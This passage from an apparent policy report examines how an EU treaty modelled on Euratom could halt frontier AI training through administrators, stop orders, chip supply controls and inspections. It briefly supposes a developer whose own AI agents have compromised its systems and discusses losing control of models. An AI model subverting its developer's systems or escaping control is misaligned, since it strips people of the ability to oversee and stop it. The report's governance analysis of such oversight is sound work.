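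The Charter also gives companies a right to be heard before an EU institution takes a decision that harms them. A hearing before the pause would defeat the pause's purpose, since the developer could copy the weights while preparing its answer. In its 2008 Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could freeze a suspect's assets without warning, but annulled the freeze on Kadi's because the EU had never told him the evidence against him. On that reasoning, a developer can have its hearing after the pause, as long as the hearing comes quickly and the developer learns enough of the evidence to contest it.

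Compensation is harder. Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* calls for an "appropriate legal procedure" to protect people whose interests have suffered, but it does not specify who pays or for what. Under the EU's usual rules, a company can claim damages only if an institution has committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law. A developer that lost a month to a reasonable suspicion that proved unfounded would probably receive nothing.

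The treaty could cover a developer's direct costs in such cases, even if nobody was at fault. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 20,000 idle chips costs $960,000 a day, or about $29 million for 30 days. Lost income from customers could be far larger if the administrators also shut down a public service. The treaty should exclude the value of a lost technical lead, which no court could calculate reliably. Claims should be paid from a separate fund, because an inspectorate that paid them from its own budget might hesitate to act.

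Administrators will make mistakes. They might corrupt a checkpoint and destroy months of work, or cut off a service that a hospital needs. The European Commission left the Lingen company legally responsible throughout its administration. That was fair because the administrators only supervised compliance with safeguards rules, but a developer should not have to pay for the results of an order it had to obey. The EU should accept liability and recover the money from an administrator only for deliberate or reckless misconduct, because otherwise few qualified people would take the job.

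### The danger of concentrating control

Administrators who control a frontier AI developer's credentials could use its models themselves, perhaps with the safeguards switched off, or let a government use them for surveillance or cyberattacks. They could thus become the kind of danger the treaty is supposed to prevent. The Lingen administrators, by contrast, could not have done much with a fuel factory for their own benefit.

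The events of June suggest that such a power could be used for political reasons. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity, and personality clashes contributed to the decision. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials before the June order. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, so its motives were not obviously hostile, but a regulator should still test such complaints independently. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities.

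The government's supporters described the bypass as a grave threat and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The public could not judge who was right, because the order contained no clear standard and the facts remained in dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for protection against political favouritism a few days before the order.

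A European treaty could reduce the risk of abuse with some specific prohibitions:

- Administrators may run a model only to test it or to keep existing services going.
- No copy of the weights may leave the developer's systems, and any access to them requires two people and leaves a permanent log.
- Governments, armed forces and intelligence services may not use the developer's models through the administrators.
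- The same people may not administer two developers at once.
- The Commission must explain any decision not to act against a comparable model.

Administration should also never become a route to public ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks what would make a government decide that a leading AI company is too important to remain in private hands. An emergency at such a company would be a tempting time to nationalize it. The treaty should therefore forbid administrators to sell shares or transfer intellectual property, and control should return automatically when the deadline passes. A judge would have to enforce these rules, since a government that wanted to keep control could easily declare that the emergency was not over.

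### Would a stop order do the job better?

A stop order requires a developer to halt a specific activity but leaves its managers in charge. It is faster than administration and restricts the developer less. It also avoids most of the problems of liability and concentrated power, because no outsider takes over the credentials. The developer's own engineers, who know the system better than anyone the Commission could send, carry out the order.

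American lawmakers have focused on powers of this kind. The House bill would let the secretary order a company to suspend or shut down a system, and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying, but would not let the secretary replace its managers. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

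Unlike the House bill, a European stop order would have to rest on explicit authority over training as well as over models that are already running. The actions the bill lists, such as ending user access, concern only running models, and the bill covers only companies that offer their systems to others. A company that trained a model solely for its own research would escape it.

The Commission need not rely entirely on the developer to obey the order. It could also tell a data-centre operator to disconnect the chips. Perez suggests similar emergency powers over the infrastructure that AI systems use. Disconnection would work well when a developer rents its computing capacity from another company, but less well if the developer owned the data centre or had secretly moved the run elsewhere.

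Critics object to mandatory shutdown mechanisms too. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the House bill for the reason its title suggests. A switch that works remotely does create a security problem, because it is an attractive target for hackers. An order that people at the site carry out by hand would be slower but harder to hijack.

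Administration becomes more attractive if a developer's managers can't be relied on to comply. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Managers who feared that a competitor was about to overtake them might pay the fines, or obey the order on paper while continuing the work under another name. The House bill would verify compliance through audits and inspections, but an administrator inside the company with authority over staff would probably discover such evasion sooner.

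A stop order is also a crude way to handle the weeks after the halt, when someone has to investigate what went wrong, decide which services are safe and test the corrections. A competent developer can do this under supervision. But if a developer's leadership has resigned, or its own AI agents have compromised its systems, the company may have no one capable of carrying out an order.

As an intermediate option, the Commission could place a monitor inside the developer with access to everything and a veto over restarting the run, but no power to give other instructions. Developers may find this easier to accept than administrators, and OpenAI has already committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. A monitor already in place before an emergency could verify compliance with a stop order within minutes, and could brief the administrators if the managers ignored it.

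The stop order should therefore be the normal measure, with administration reserved for developers that defy the order or cannot carry it out. The case for keeping administration available is mostly theoretical. Anthropic obeyed the American order while disputing it, and the company at Lingen accepted its administrators, so neither episode shows what would happen if a company resisted. Both measures would also fail if nobody had the technical means to stop the system. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. For agentic systems, which act with little supervision, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority.

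## Withdrawing the material: ownership, supply and access to chips

A developer that ignores an order to stop training still needs chips to continue. Euratom's equivalent of taking them away is to withdraw nuclear materials, the most severe sanction in Article 83. None of the nine known decisions under that article withdrew any material. The sanction seems to fit the treaty, under which the Community owns all enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use and a public agency must sign the contracts to buy them. In practice, however, this ownership has almost no effect, and the agency mostly signs contracts that companies have already negotiated.

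### What the Community owns

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* makes special fissile materials the property of the Community, even if a private company produced or imported them. National law decides who owns natural uranium. France wanted wider public ownership and West Germany resisted it. According to CVCE, the six governments did not agree to limit Community ownership to special fissile materials until February 1957, a month before they signed the treaty.

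Article 87 restores most of the rights lost under Article 86 by giving anyone who has lawfully acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, safety rules and the agency's rights.

The treaty also avoids any payment for the transfer of ownership. Suppose a power company imports enriched uranium worth €10 million. Under Article 89, the Community owes the company €10 million for taking ownership, and the company owes the Community the same amount for keeping the uranium, so the two debts cancel. If the uranium later loses value, the company bears the loss.

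Under these accounts, a company that returns material to the Community receives a credit for its value and can demand the money. The treaty does not specify whether this also applies when the Commission withdraws material as a sanction under Article 83. If so, the Commission would have to pay an offender for its uranium.

The power to withdraw material does not depend on ownership, because Article 83 also covers natural uranium, which the Community does not own. National authorities must enforce a decision ordering a company to surrender material. The Commission may have avoided this sanction because some offenders had already shipped their material away, and because taking uranium from a working fuel factory would close it and require another licensed site to store the stock.

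### The Supply Agency and the courts

The treaty's drafters expected uranium to be scarce, so they created the Euratom Supply Agency, which the Commission supervises. Article 57 gives the Agency the first option to acquire nuclear materials produced in the Community. Article 52 gives it the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material comes from. Users were supposed to send their orders to the Agency, which would match them with producers' offers and, if there was not enough material, share it out in proportion to the orders.

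The shortage never came, and the Agency soon relaxed the system. From 1960, users could negotiate directly with suppliers of natural uranium and then submit the contract to the Agency. If it did not object within eight days, the law treated the Agency as having concluded the contract.

France stopped using the Agency altogether. The French atomic energy commission bought and sold enriched uranium and plutonium without telling the Agency, including 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. The European Commission discovered the deals in 1968 and sued France in 1971.

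The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Case 7/71* (1971) sets out France's defence. The treaty allowed the Council to confirm the supply rules after seven years and otherwise required it to adopt new ones. The Council had done neither, so France argued that the rules had lapsed at the end of 1964. France also argued that the Agency had only ever applied them as a formality, because natural uranium was plentiful and the United States was almost the only seller of enriched uranium.

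The Court rejected both arguments. It held that member states had given real powers to a permanent community and could not take them back unless the treaty expressly allowed it. A change in the market might make the rules less necessary, but they remained binding. The judges described the supply rules as temporary, applying until the Council decided otherwise. The Council never replaced them, and they are still in force 55 years later.

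A power in such a treaty can thus survive long neglect, but the Agency could not refuse deals it had never seen. An AI agency would need records from another source, such as a chip register, to find contracts that companies had withheld.

The Court narrowed the Agency's monopoly in 2006, in a dispute about Brazilian uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reports that INB, Brazil's nuclear fuel company, had uranium enriched by the European company Urenco and stored it in Germany. In 1993 INB arranged to supply some of the uranium to American power stations through Nuexco, a trading firm that went bankrupt two years later. INB, a Texas utility and the Swiss bank UBS all claimed the uranium. INB argued that Euratom's rules had prevented ownership from passing to anyone else.

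The answer depended partly on whether enrichment counts as producing nuclear material or processing it. The Agency must sign contracts for material produced in Europe, but companies only have to notify it when they process material and return it to the customer. Grunwald (2010) writes in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* that the Commission and France had disagreed about this for decades. The Commission, where he was a legal adviser, considered enrichment production because it creates the decisive part of the material's value.

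The Court sided with France. It also held that the customer need not get the same uranium back, as long as the quantity and quality correspond (ruling reproduced in Times Higher Education, *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, 2006). Foreign customers therefore only have to notify the Agency of their enrichment contracts, as Agence Europe (2006) reported. Under Article 75, uranium that a European plant processes for them and sends back abroad does not become Community property.

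Renting chips is similar to having uranium enriched. A customer sends data to a data centre for expensive processing and gets back a model. If an AI treaty controlled only the supply of chips, a court could decide that cloud computing was a service outside its scope, so the treaty should cover cloud contracts by name.

### What the Agency does now

Today the buyer and seller negotiate a contract, sign it and send it to the Agency within 10 working days. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*, the Agency normally has another 10 working days to sign or refuse. It must give reasons for a refusal, and the parties can appeal to the Commission. Contracts longer than 10 years and exports of material produced in the Community also need the Commission's authorisation. The Commission upheld the Agency's decision in each of the few appeals so far, according to the European Union's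 *Euratom Supply Agency*.

The Agency has sometimes used its power to refuse. In the 1990s it tried to limit Europe's dependence on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, and prevented the German power company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems from buying such uranium under a 1993 contract. The company sued, but the EU courts upheld the Agency's policy.

The Agency now relies more on advice in dealing with Russian supplies. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* recommends larger stocks, long-term contracts and, ideally, at least one supplier based in the EU. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* reports that every EU operator of Russian-designed VVER reactors had a contract with an alternative fuel supplier by the end of 2025. But Russia still provided 16% of the EU's natural uranium in 2025.

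Russia also provided 22.6% of the EU's uranium enrichment, down from 23.6% in 2024, although the amount rose by 12%, according to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise as region seeks to curb* (2026). The EU has not banned these imports. De Briant (2026) reports in *Russia’s nuclear industry remains the EU’s sanctions exception* that the EU promised to restrict new supply contracts but never did.

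An agency that signs every contract lets the EU see how much it depends on foreign fuel and gives it a legal way to reduce that dependence. But the agency cannot replace the enrichment plants the EU lacks, and it is unlikely to refuse many contracts while governments still want the fuel. An AI agency would have the same difficulty with American chips.

### Public ownership of chips

An AI treaty could give the EU ownership of all accelerators in large clusters and leave companies free to use them. EU law generally leaves property rules to the member states, so the treaty would need an express exception, as Euratom has for special fissile materials.

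Article 17 of the EU Charter also requires fair compensation when the law deprives someone of property. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the example site's 32,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1 billion. The EU could try to avoid paying by copying Euratom's cancelling entries, but a court might not accept this, because the company would lose the right to sell its chips or borrow against them.

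Borrowing matters far more for chips than it did for uranium in 1957. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has raised billions of dollars in loans secured on its chips. The main objection to public ownership is that few banks would accept EU-owned chips as security, which would make European data centres more expensive to finance. Disputes over ownership could also last for years, as they did after Nuexco's bankruptcy.

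The EU would gain little from owning the chips. It can order a company to stop using chips without owning them, just as the Commission can withdraw natural uranium that belongs to someone else. Ownership would help mainly if a developer went bankrupt and its creditors wanted to sell the chips to an unsuitable buyer. Requiring permission for large sales would deal with that more cheaply. For the planned gigafactories, the EU and national governments could write similar conditions into their funding agreements.

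### Approval of large contracts

An agency could instead approve large purchases of chips and large cloud contracts. For purchases, the threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents suggested earlier for full accounts would also work here. For cloud contracts, a drafter could start from the computing time needed for 10^25 operations. At the realistic H100 speed used earlier, this is:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

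That is about 800 H100s running for a year, which would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. The treaty could require approval whenever one customer and its affiliates rent more than this much compute in 12 months.

Requiring approval would restrict the freedom to conduct a business and trade in goods and services, including trade with countries that have agreements with the EU. These restrictions are easier to justify than a transfer of ownership if the treaty lists the grounds for refusal, sets short deadlines and allows an appeal to a court.

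The grounds for refusing supply would have to differ from Euratom's, because an AI agency would have to consider what buyers intend to do with the chips. Article 52 forbids the Supply Agency to discriminate between users on that basis, unless the intended use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. The safest approach would be to define prohibited uses elsewhere in the treaty, such as training in defiance of a stop order, and let the AI agency refuse a contract only if it had evidence of such a use.

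The agency would learn about large projects before the chips were running, and could refuse a customer that had already broken the rules. But it would miss companies that supply themselves. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators and trains models on them in its own data centres, so there may be no cloud contract to approve. The treaty should count a large internal allocation of chips as a contract.

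The strongest reason for caution is that officials would influence which companies can compete. If chips were scarce, even a short delay could make a start-up lose its place in the queue. If the agency approved every contract, the procedure would achieve no more than notification and be more expensive. It would be better to require only notification and let the contract proceed unless the agency objected within 10 working days.

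### Suspending access after a breach

Suspension would apply only to a developer that had broken a rule, for example by continuing a training run after an order to stop. It would not affect other companies' contracts or take away anyone's ownership, so this option raises the fewest legal difficulties. The treaty would still have to protect data-centre operators from claims by the customers they cut off. Article 83 allows "total or partial" withdrawal, and similar flexibility would let the Commission suspend training while hospitals and businesses continued to use the developer's safe models.

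As with a stop order, the difficult case is a developer that owns its data centre. Suppose the 20,000 accelerators at the example site are in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each. Removing them would mean moving 2,500 servers weighing about 325 tonnes in total.

Inspectors could instead disconnect and seal the fast links between the servers. A single server with eight H100s could still run many models for customers, but it would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 operations. If the developer broke the seals, the Commission could move the chips to a supervised store. Article 80 of the Euratom Treaty already allows the Commission to require that surplus fissile material be kept in such a store, where it remains available to its holder.

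The main objection to suspension is that a developer cut off in Europe could rent chips elsewhere. The run would then be delayed only until the developer had moved its model and found new capacity. Suspension is still the best of the three options, because it targets the offender and can start immediately without an agency to manage the whole market.

### Why Europe buys its chips elsewhere

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI accelerators in European data centres, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Much of the accelerators' high-speed memory comes from South Korea. Europe's large chip companies, such as Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, mainly serve carmakers and other industries that need reliability more than top speed.

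Europe has few large makers of phones or computers that could have supported a factory for the most advanced chips. Such a factory costs $20 billion or more, and TSMC spreads the expense over customers around the world. Intel makes advanced processors in Ireland, but in 2025 it cancelled a much larger project in Magdeburg, Germany. The factory that TSMC and three European partners are building in Dresden will use older production methods than an H100 requires.

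Europe does control one essential step, lithography, in which machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. Their mirrors come from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers would struggle to expand. If it also withheld spare parts and maintenance, existing factories would gradually produce less.

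This leverage works too slowly to enforce a stop order. A lithography machine prints chips for many years, and withholding new machines does not affect the accelerators already in data centres. The United States had more direct control in the 1950s, because reactors needed regular deliveries of its enriched uranium.

Europe also cannot use the leverage alone. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and its machines contain American technology, so Washington can also restrict their export. The Dutch government, rather than the Commission, issues the export licences. A serious embargo would hurt TSMC, ASML's most important customer for these machines, and Europe would soon run short of TSMC's chips. The United States could retaliate by limiting sales of accelerators to Europe.

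Lithography is more useful for bargaining for information. If the Dutch government agreed, Europe could offer chipmakers reliable access to machines and maintenance in return for records of the accelerators they ship to European buyers. TSMC could supply production totals, and Nvidia could supply serial numbers and the names of its first customers. The companies would find this much easier to accept than a European right to decide who may buy advanced chips.

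## Defence uses, computing abroad and states that leave

Even with all the powers described so far, an inspectorate would cover only civil computing in the countries that had signed the treaty. Euratom's safeguards likewise exempt military material, its inspectors work only in member states, and a member can leave. These limits would matter more for AI, because armed forces can use the same models as everyone else and most of the world's AI chips are outside Europe.

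### What Article 84 exempts

Article 84 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* forbids discrimination according to the intended use of nuclear material. It exempts material meant for defence only while it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. On this wording, a government cannot exempt a stock of enriched uranium just by saying that its navy will need it in future.

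Only states with nuclear weapons benefit from the exemption. All nuclear material in the other member states stays under safeguards, as Mildenstein explains in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Since the United Kingdom left, that makes France the only country that can use it. The European Commission's 2025 regulation has a separate chapter for French sites:

| Site or material in France | Rule |
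|---|---|
| Assigned to defence | No safeguards |
| May go to defence later | The Commission and France agree on the procedures |
| Site that alternates between civil material and material that may go to defence | The operator declares the site's technical characteristics and keeps full accounts of the civil material |
| Site that handles civil and defence material at the same time | The same, with exceptions for national security |

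These rules still leave Euratom much to inspect. Calvez, Barriere and colleagues (2023), in *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France*, count nearly 180 material balance areas and report that Euratom safeguards all civil material in the country. They work for the French authorities and nuclear operators, so they know the sites but have an interest in presenting the arrangement as sound. The arrangement is probably weakest for material that may later go to defence, because the Commission has to negotiate the safeguards procedures for it with the state it is inspecting.

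### Two cases the Commission lost

From 1962 to 1996 the British Ministry of Defence ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich to train personnel and support research for nuclear submarines. Article 37 of the treaty requires states to send the Commission data on their plans for disposing of radioactive waste, but Britain refused to send any for Jason. The Commission sued, arguing that the public needs the same protection from radiation whether the source is civil or military.

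The Court of Justice ruled for Britain in April 2005 (Case C-61/03). According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges concluded that the Euratom Treaty did not cover military activities, mainly because it had no clauses protecting national defence interests. The treaty on the common market, which the same states signed on the same day, did have such clauses.

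The second case concerned HMS Tireless, a British submarine that arrived in Gibraltar in May 2000 with a crack in its reactor's cooling circuit. A Euratom directive requires governments to tell people in advance what to do in a radiological emergency, and the Commission argued that Britain had not done so. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, points out that British rules required a ten-kilometre protection zone, but most people within that distance lived in Spain, where no emergency plan covered them.

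Leendert Geelhoed, the advocate general who advised the Court, thought Britain could have met its duty by sending residents a copy of the emergency plan, which would have posed little risk to the submarine. But he considered the Jason ruling too categorical to allow an exception, and in March 2006 the Court agreed (Case C-65/04).

In the Jason case, Geelhoed had recommended a narrower exemption. Governments would have had to disclose information unless it compromised "the essential interests of national security", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Court rejected this. Because the Euratom Treaty has no general defence clause, armed forces received a wider exemption than a carefully written clause would have given them. An AI treaty should include such a clause and state that the rest of the treaty applies to military work.

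The Court suggested that the Community could regulate military radiation risks under its other treaty. AI law currently has no such fallback, because the AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A broad exemption can also extend to private companies. In 2003 Britain declared that a waste-disposal project at Devonport Dockyards was military because the company involved refitted submarines there, according to Agence Europe. An AI developer with a defence contract could make the same argument about its data centre.

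### Drawing the line for AI

Uranium in a submarine's reactor is not available to a power station, but a developer can give an army a copy of a model and go on selling the original to hospitals, and a data centre can serve both from the same racks. Exempting a whole model or commercial data centre because the military uses it therefore makes little sense. A drafter could define the exemption in several other ways.

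The simplest option is to exempt data centres that armed forces own and use exclusively. Inspectors could still record the chips that enter them. But a government could then train its most dangerous model there without inspection, and losing control of that model would be as harmful as losing control of a civilian one. The treaty could cap each exempt site at 1,000 H100-equivalents. At realistic speed, a site of that size would need more than nine months to perform 10^25 operations. Armed forces that wanted their own frontier models would presumably reject the cap.

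A rule based on the stage of development would be closer to Article 84. Inspectors could examine the original training run, whoever paid for it. The exemption would begin when the armed forces adapted a copy of the model for military use, and would apply only to that copy. But developers now do much of their training after the initial run, so a government could describe a major improvement as an adaptation. Limiting the computation allowed for an adaptation, perhaps to a tenth of that used in the original run, would help, although some dangerous abilities may need much less.

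The French rules on mixed sites are a useful model for shared data centres. The operator would report defence work as a single line in its chip-hour accounts, and inspectors would check the total without seeing the jobs. However, even a modest defence share can hide a lot of computing. The example site's 20,000 accelerators are equivalent to 32,000 H100s. If the site reserved 10% of its time for defence, that would equal 3,200 H100s working full time, which could perform 10^25 operations in about three months at realistic speed. The treaty would need a ceiling on defence hours, but a government could get round it by dividing the work among several sites.

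Geelhoed's test would avoid fixed categories. A government would have to justify each refusal to disclose information, and a judge with security clearance would review the refusal. But judges tend to defer to governments on defence, and a review could take longer than the training run.

The best combination is probably the stage rule for models and the French rule for shared sites, with Geelhoed's test for disputes. Military developers should also have to report a loss of control or a theft of weights, at least to a small group of cleared officials. This is needed because, as the Tireless case shows, people across a border may face danger from a military activity without having any say in it.

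Agreement on any exemption will be harder than it was in 1957, when France insisted on freedom for its weapons programme. Only France can now use Euratom's exemption, but all 27 member states have armed forces or security services that could use an exemption for AI.

### Europe's share of the world's computing

Euratom's inspectors have authority only inside the member states. For AI, that would exclude most of the world's computing capacity.

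Abecassis and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the EU has 5% of the world's AI compute, and that still looks about right. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gave the same figure for Europe in October, against 75% for the United States. Such estimates may share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The usual figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems up to March 2025.

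Newer work using other methods gives similar results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection, uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, uses a list of known and planned data centres to put Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. That figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share would be smaller.

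Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100 chips in operation at the start of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million, according to Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*. They expect Europe to have about 3.2 million by 2030 if confirmed and likely projects go ahead, against at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of the world total will peak at 8% in 2028 and fall to just over 5% by 2031. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, calls for a 15% share by 2030, which would still leave 85% elsewhere.

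Frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* includes a chart, using data up to August 2026, in which the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models. The chart assigns each model to the country of the organisation that made it, though the chips may be in another country. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) count 40 foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

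Europe's small share of computing power is still large enough to be dangerous. If all 123,000 H100-equivalents worked on one job at 40% of top speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in less than two and a half days. They are now scattered among clusters, most of which are too small for frontier work. But Andersson Lipcsey and Negele report rapid progress since 2023 in distributed training, which lets data centres in different places share a training run.

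Distributed training would also let a developer put part of a run in Europe and the rest abroad, so inspectors at the European site might see only a small job. The treaty should therefore require any European site that takes part in a run to declare the size of the whole run and the location of the other sites.

### American owners, rented chips and imported models

Under Article 41 of the 2025 regulation, if someone outside the Community controls a nuclear installation, its local management must fulfil the operator's duties. The Lingen fuel factory had an American parent, but the administrators could do their work because the uranium, the records and the staff were in Germany.

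Many of the AI sites that European inspectors would visit also serve American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, says that most data centres under construction in Europe serve American technology giants (cited in 冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*).

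The local managers of such a site might control the cooling and the doors but have no access to the training job. Copying Article 41 would then make them responsible for orders they could not carry out. The treaty should require them to show, before a large site opens, that they can pause a job, preserve its logs and block outgoing transfers without permission from head office. The Commission could then stop work in Europe, but the parent company could still resume the run in Texas from a checkpoint it had already copied, and American law might forbid the company to hand over some of its records.

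If a European developer rents chips abroad, the treaty can regulate the developer instead of the data centre. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so this would cover a common arrangement. The treaty could require European companies to declare any foreign contract above 7 million chip-hours a year, the threshold suggested earlier for cloud contracts. It could also require them to keep their logs and checkpoints available to inspectors, who could repeat samples of the training on their own cluster in Europe.

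The inspectors would need the other government's consent to visit the foreign site. A developer could also avoid the duty by signing the contract through an affiliate outside Europe, so the duty should apply to every entity the developer controls.

The United States has already encountered the problem with rules that apply only to the chips themselves. Its export controls restricted shipments to China but generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in other countries over the cloud, as Epoch AI observed in April 2026. The American rule on remote access that took effect in November was meant to narrow this gap.

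The EU has least control over a model that a foreign company trains in its own country. If the company wants to sell the model in Europe, the Commission can already demand an evaluation under the AI Act and keep it off the market. A treaty could go further and make sales conditional on proof of how the developer trained the model, including access to its logs. But this pressure works only once the company wants European customers, and by then the model may already exist. A company that uses its best model only for its own research can ignore this pressure, and nobody can effectively recall a model whose weights are free to download.

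Shutting out a leading model would also hurt European businesses that depend on it. Draghi warns that a future American government could make access to frontier models conditional on changes to Europe's digital rules. The EU's threat to exclude companies from its market is therefore more credible against one company among several than against the whole American industry.

### What Britain had to rebuild

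A state can leave Euratom by the same procedure as for leaving the EU, because Article 106a of the Euratom treaty applies the EU's exit clause. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply until the end of that year, so it had 45 months from giving notice to prepare.

When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it had to replace the Commission's inspectors, its arrangements with the IAEA and Euratom's agreements with nuclear suppliers. Parliament passed a safeguards law in 2018, and the government signed new agreements with the IAEA that June. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* lists cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Euratom. The American agreement was essential because US law requires one before companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel.

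The Office now supervises 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders of nuclear material. In 2025 it carried out 20 inspections and sent the IAEA over a thousand reports, containing about 500,000 lines of accounts. It was still helping the IAEA understand why these reports differed from the records at British sites. Converting between the formats that the two sets of rules require introduces discrepancies. Britain already had a nuclear regulator and decades of accounts, so a state that had relied entirely on a common AI inspectorate would find the change harder.

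Britain's exit from Euratom also reduced outside scrutiny. The Commission's inspectors had access to civil nuclear material throughout the country. The IAEA now inspects four designated facilities at two sites, where it made 31 visits in 2025. Elsewhere, a British agency checks British operators, some of them state-owned. An AI developer with close ties to its government might welcome a similar change from EU to national inspection.

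The Office's report does not give the cost of setting up the new system. For AI, the earlier estimate of 200 staff and €38 million a year for the whole EU is a rough guide. If staff and costs fell in proportion, a departing state with a fifth of the sites would need about 40 people and €7.6 million a year. It would actually need more, because even a small inspectorate needs a register, lawyers and specialists in workload verification. A cluster for repeating training runs would cost extra.

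These sums would not deter a government from leaving, and it might not rebuild an inspection system at all. Britain needed credible safeguards to keep trading in nuclear material and equipment. Chip suppliers do not generally require their customers to accept safety inspections, and AI has no counterpart of the IAEA to require them. A state could leave an AI treaty, keep buying chips and invite developers to work there without inspections.

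The treaty could make leaving less attractive by requiring two years' notice and continuing inspections throughout that period. Members could also agree not to send large numbers of chips or frontier model weights to a former member that lacked equivalent controls. However, a developer could move its weights before the restrictions began, and the European court would lose its authority over the state once it left. Contracts would still apply after that, so if the EU had helped to pay for a gigafactory, its funding agreement could require the owner to keep admitting inspectors or repay the money.

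### What Europe could stop alone

The table assumes that the treaty contains all the powers proposed so far and that the work is civil.

| Developer and location of the chips | What the EU could do alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| European developer, chips in the EU | Stop the run, seal the chips and appoint administrators | Nothing |
| American developer, chips in the EU | Stop the work at that site | American help to prevent the run from resuming elsewhere |
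| European developer, rented chips abroad | Order the developer to stop, and fine it | The host government's help to enter or disconnect the site |
| American or Chinese developer, chips at home, model for sale in the EU | Keep the model off the market | That government's agreement to inspect or halt training |
| American or Chinese developer, chips at home, no sales in the EU | Almost nothing | The same agreement |

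A Europe-only regime could therefore stop a reckless European developer and prevent foreign companies from using Europe to avoid controls at home, but it could not stop most of today's frontier training. Its orders might push some work to countries with weaker supervision, although moving a large run takes time if spare chips are scarce.

An agreement with the United States would add far more than any plausible growth in Europe's own computing. It would have to let each side's inspectors verify large runs on the other's territory, and oblige both governments to enforce a stop order if a developer moved the work across the Atlantic. Euratom's existing agreements are only a partial model, because they do not give its inspectors authority outside its member states. Mildenstein lists nine partners, including the United States but not China, and the agreements cover matters such as trade, safeguards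 and export controls.

China would have to join for a halt to cover nearly all frontier training. It makes some of its own AI chips, so records from Nvidia and TSMC would not show its full capacity. Chinese inspectors would presumably expect access to American and European sites in return, so any such agreement would need a way to verify compliance without exposing model weights.

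## Getting such a treaty agreed: legal routes and political conditions

Before the EU could negotiate mutual inspections with the United States or China, its own governments would have to agree on the powers they wanted. They could amend the EU treaties, found a separate community like Euratom, sign a treaty among willing states or pass ordinary EU legislation. Because ordinary legislation could put much of the plan into effect, the main obstacles are political. Most of the conditions that helped Euratom in 1957 are missing in late 2026.

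### The legal routes compared

The durations below have different starting points, so they are only a rough guide. The abbreviations refer to the EU's two main treaties: TEU is the Treaty on European Union, and TFEU is the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Route | Agreement needed | Precedent and duration | Powers it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the EU treaties (Article 48 TEU) | All 27 governments, then ratification by all 27 states | Treaty of Lisbon: 28 months from the start of negotiations | All those proposed so far |
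| Separate community | Every founding state, then ratification by each | Euratom: 31 months from the Messina conference | All, with a matching change to the EU treaties |
| Treaty among willing states | The states that sign; the text sets how many must ratify | European Stability Mechanism: 8 months from signature | Inspections and orders by a new body in those states |
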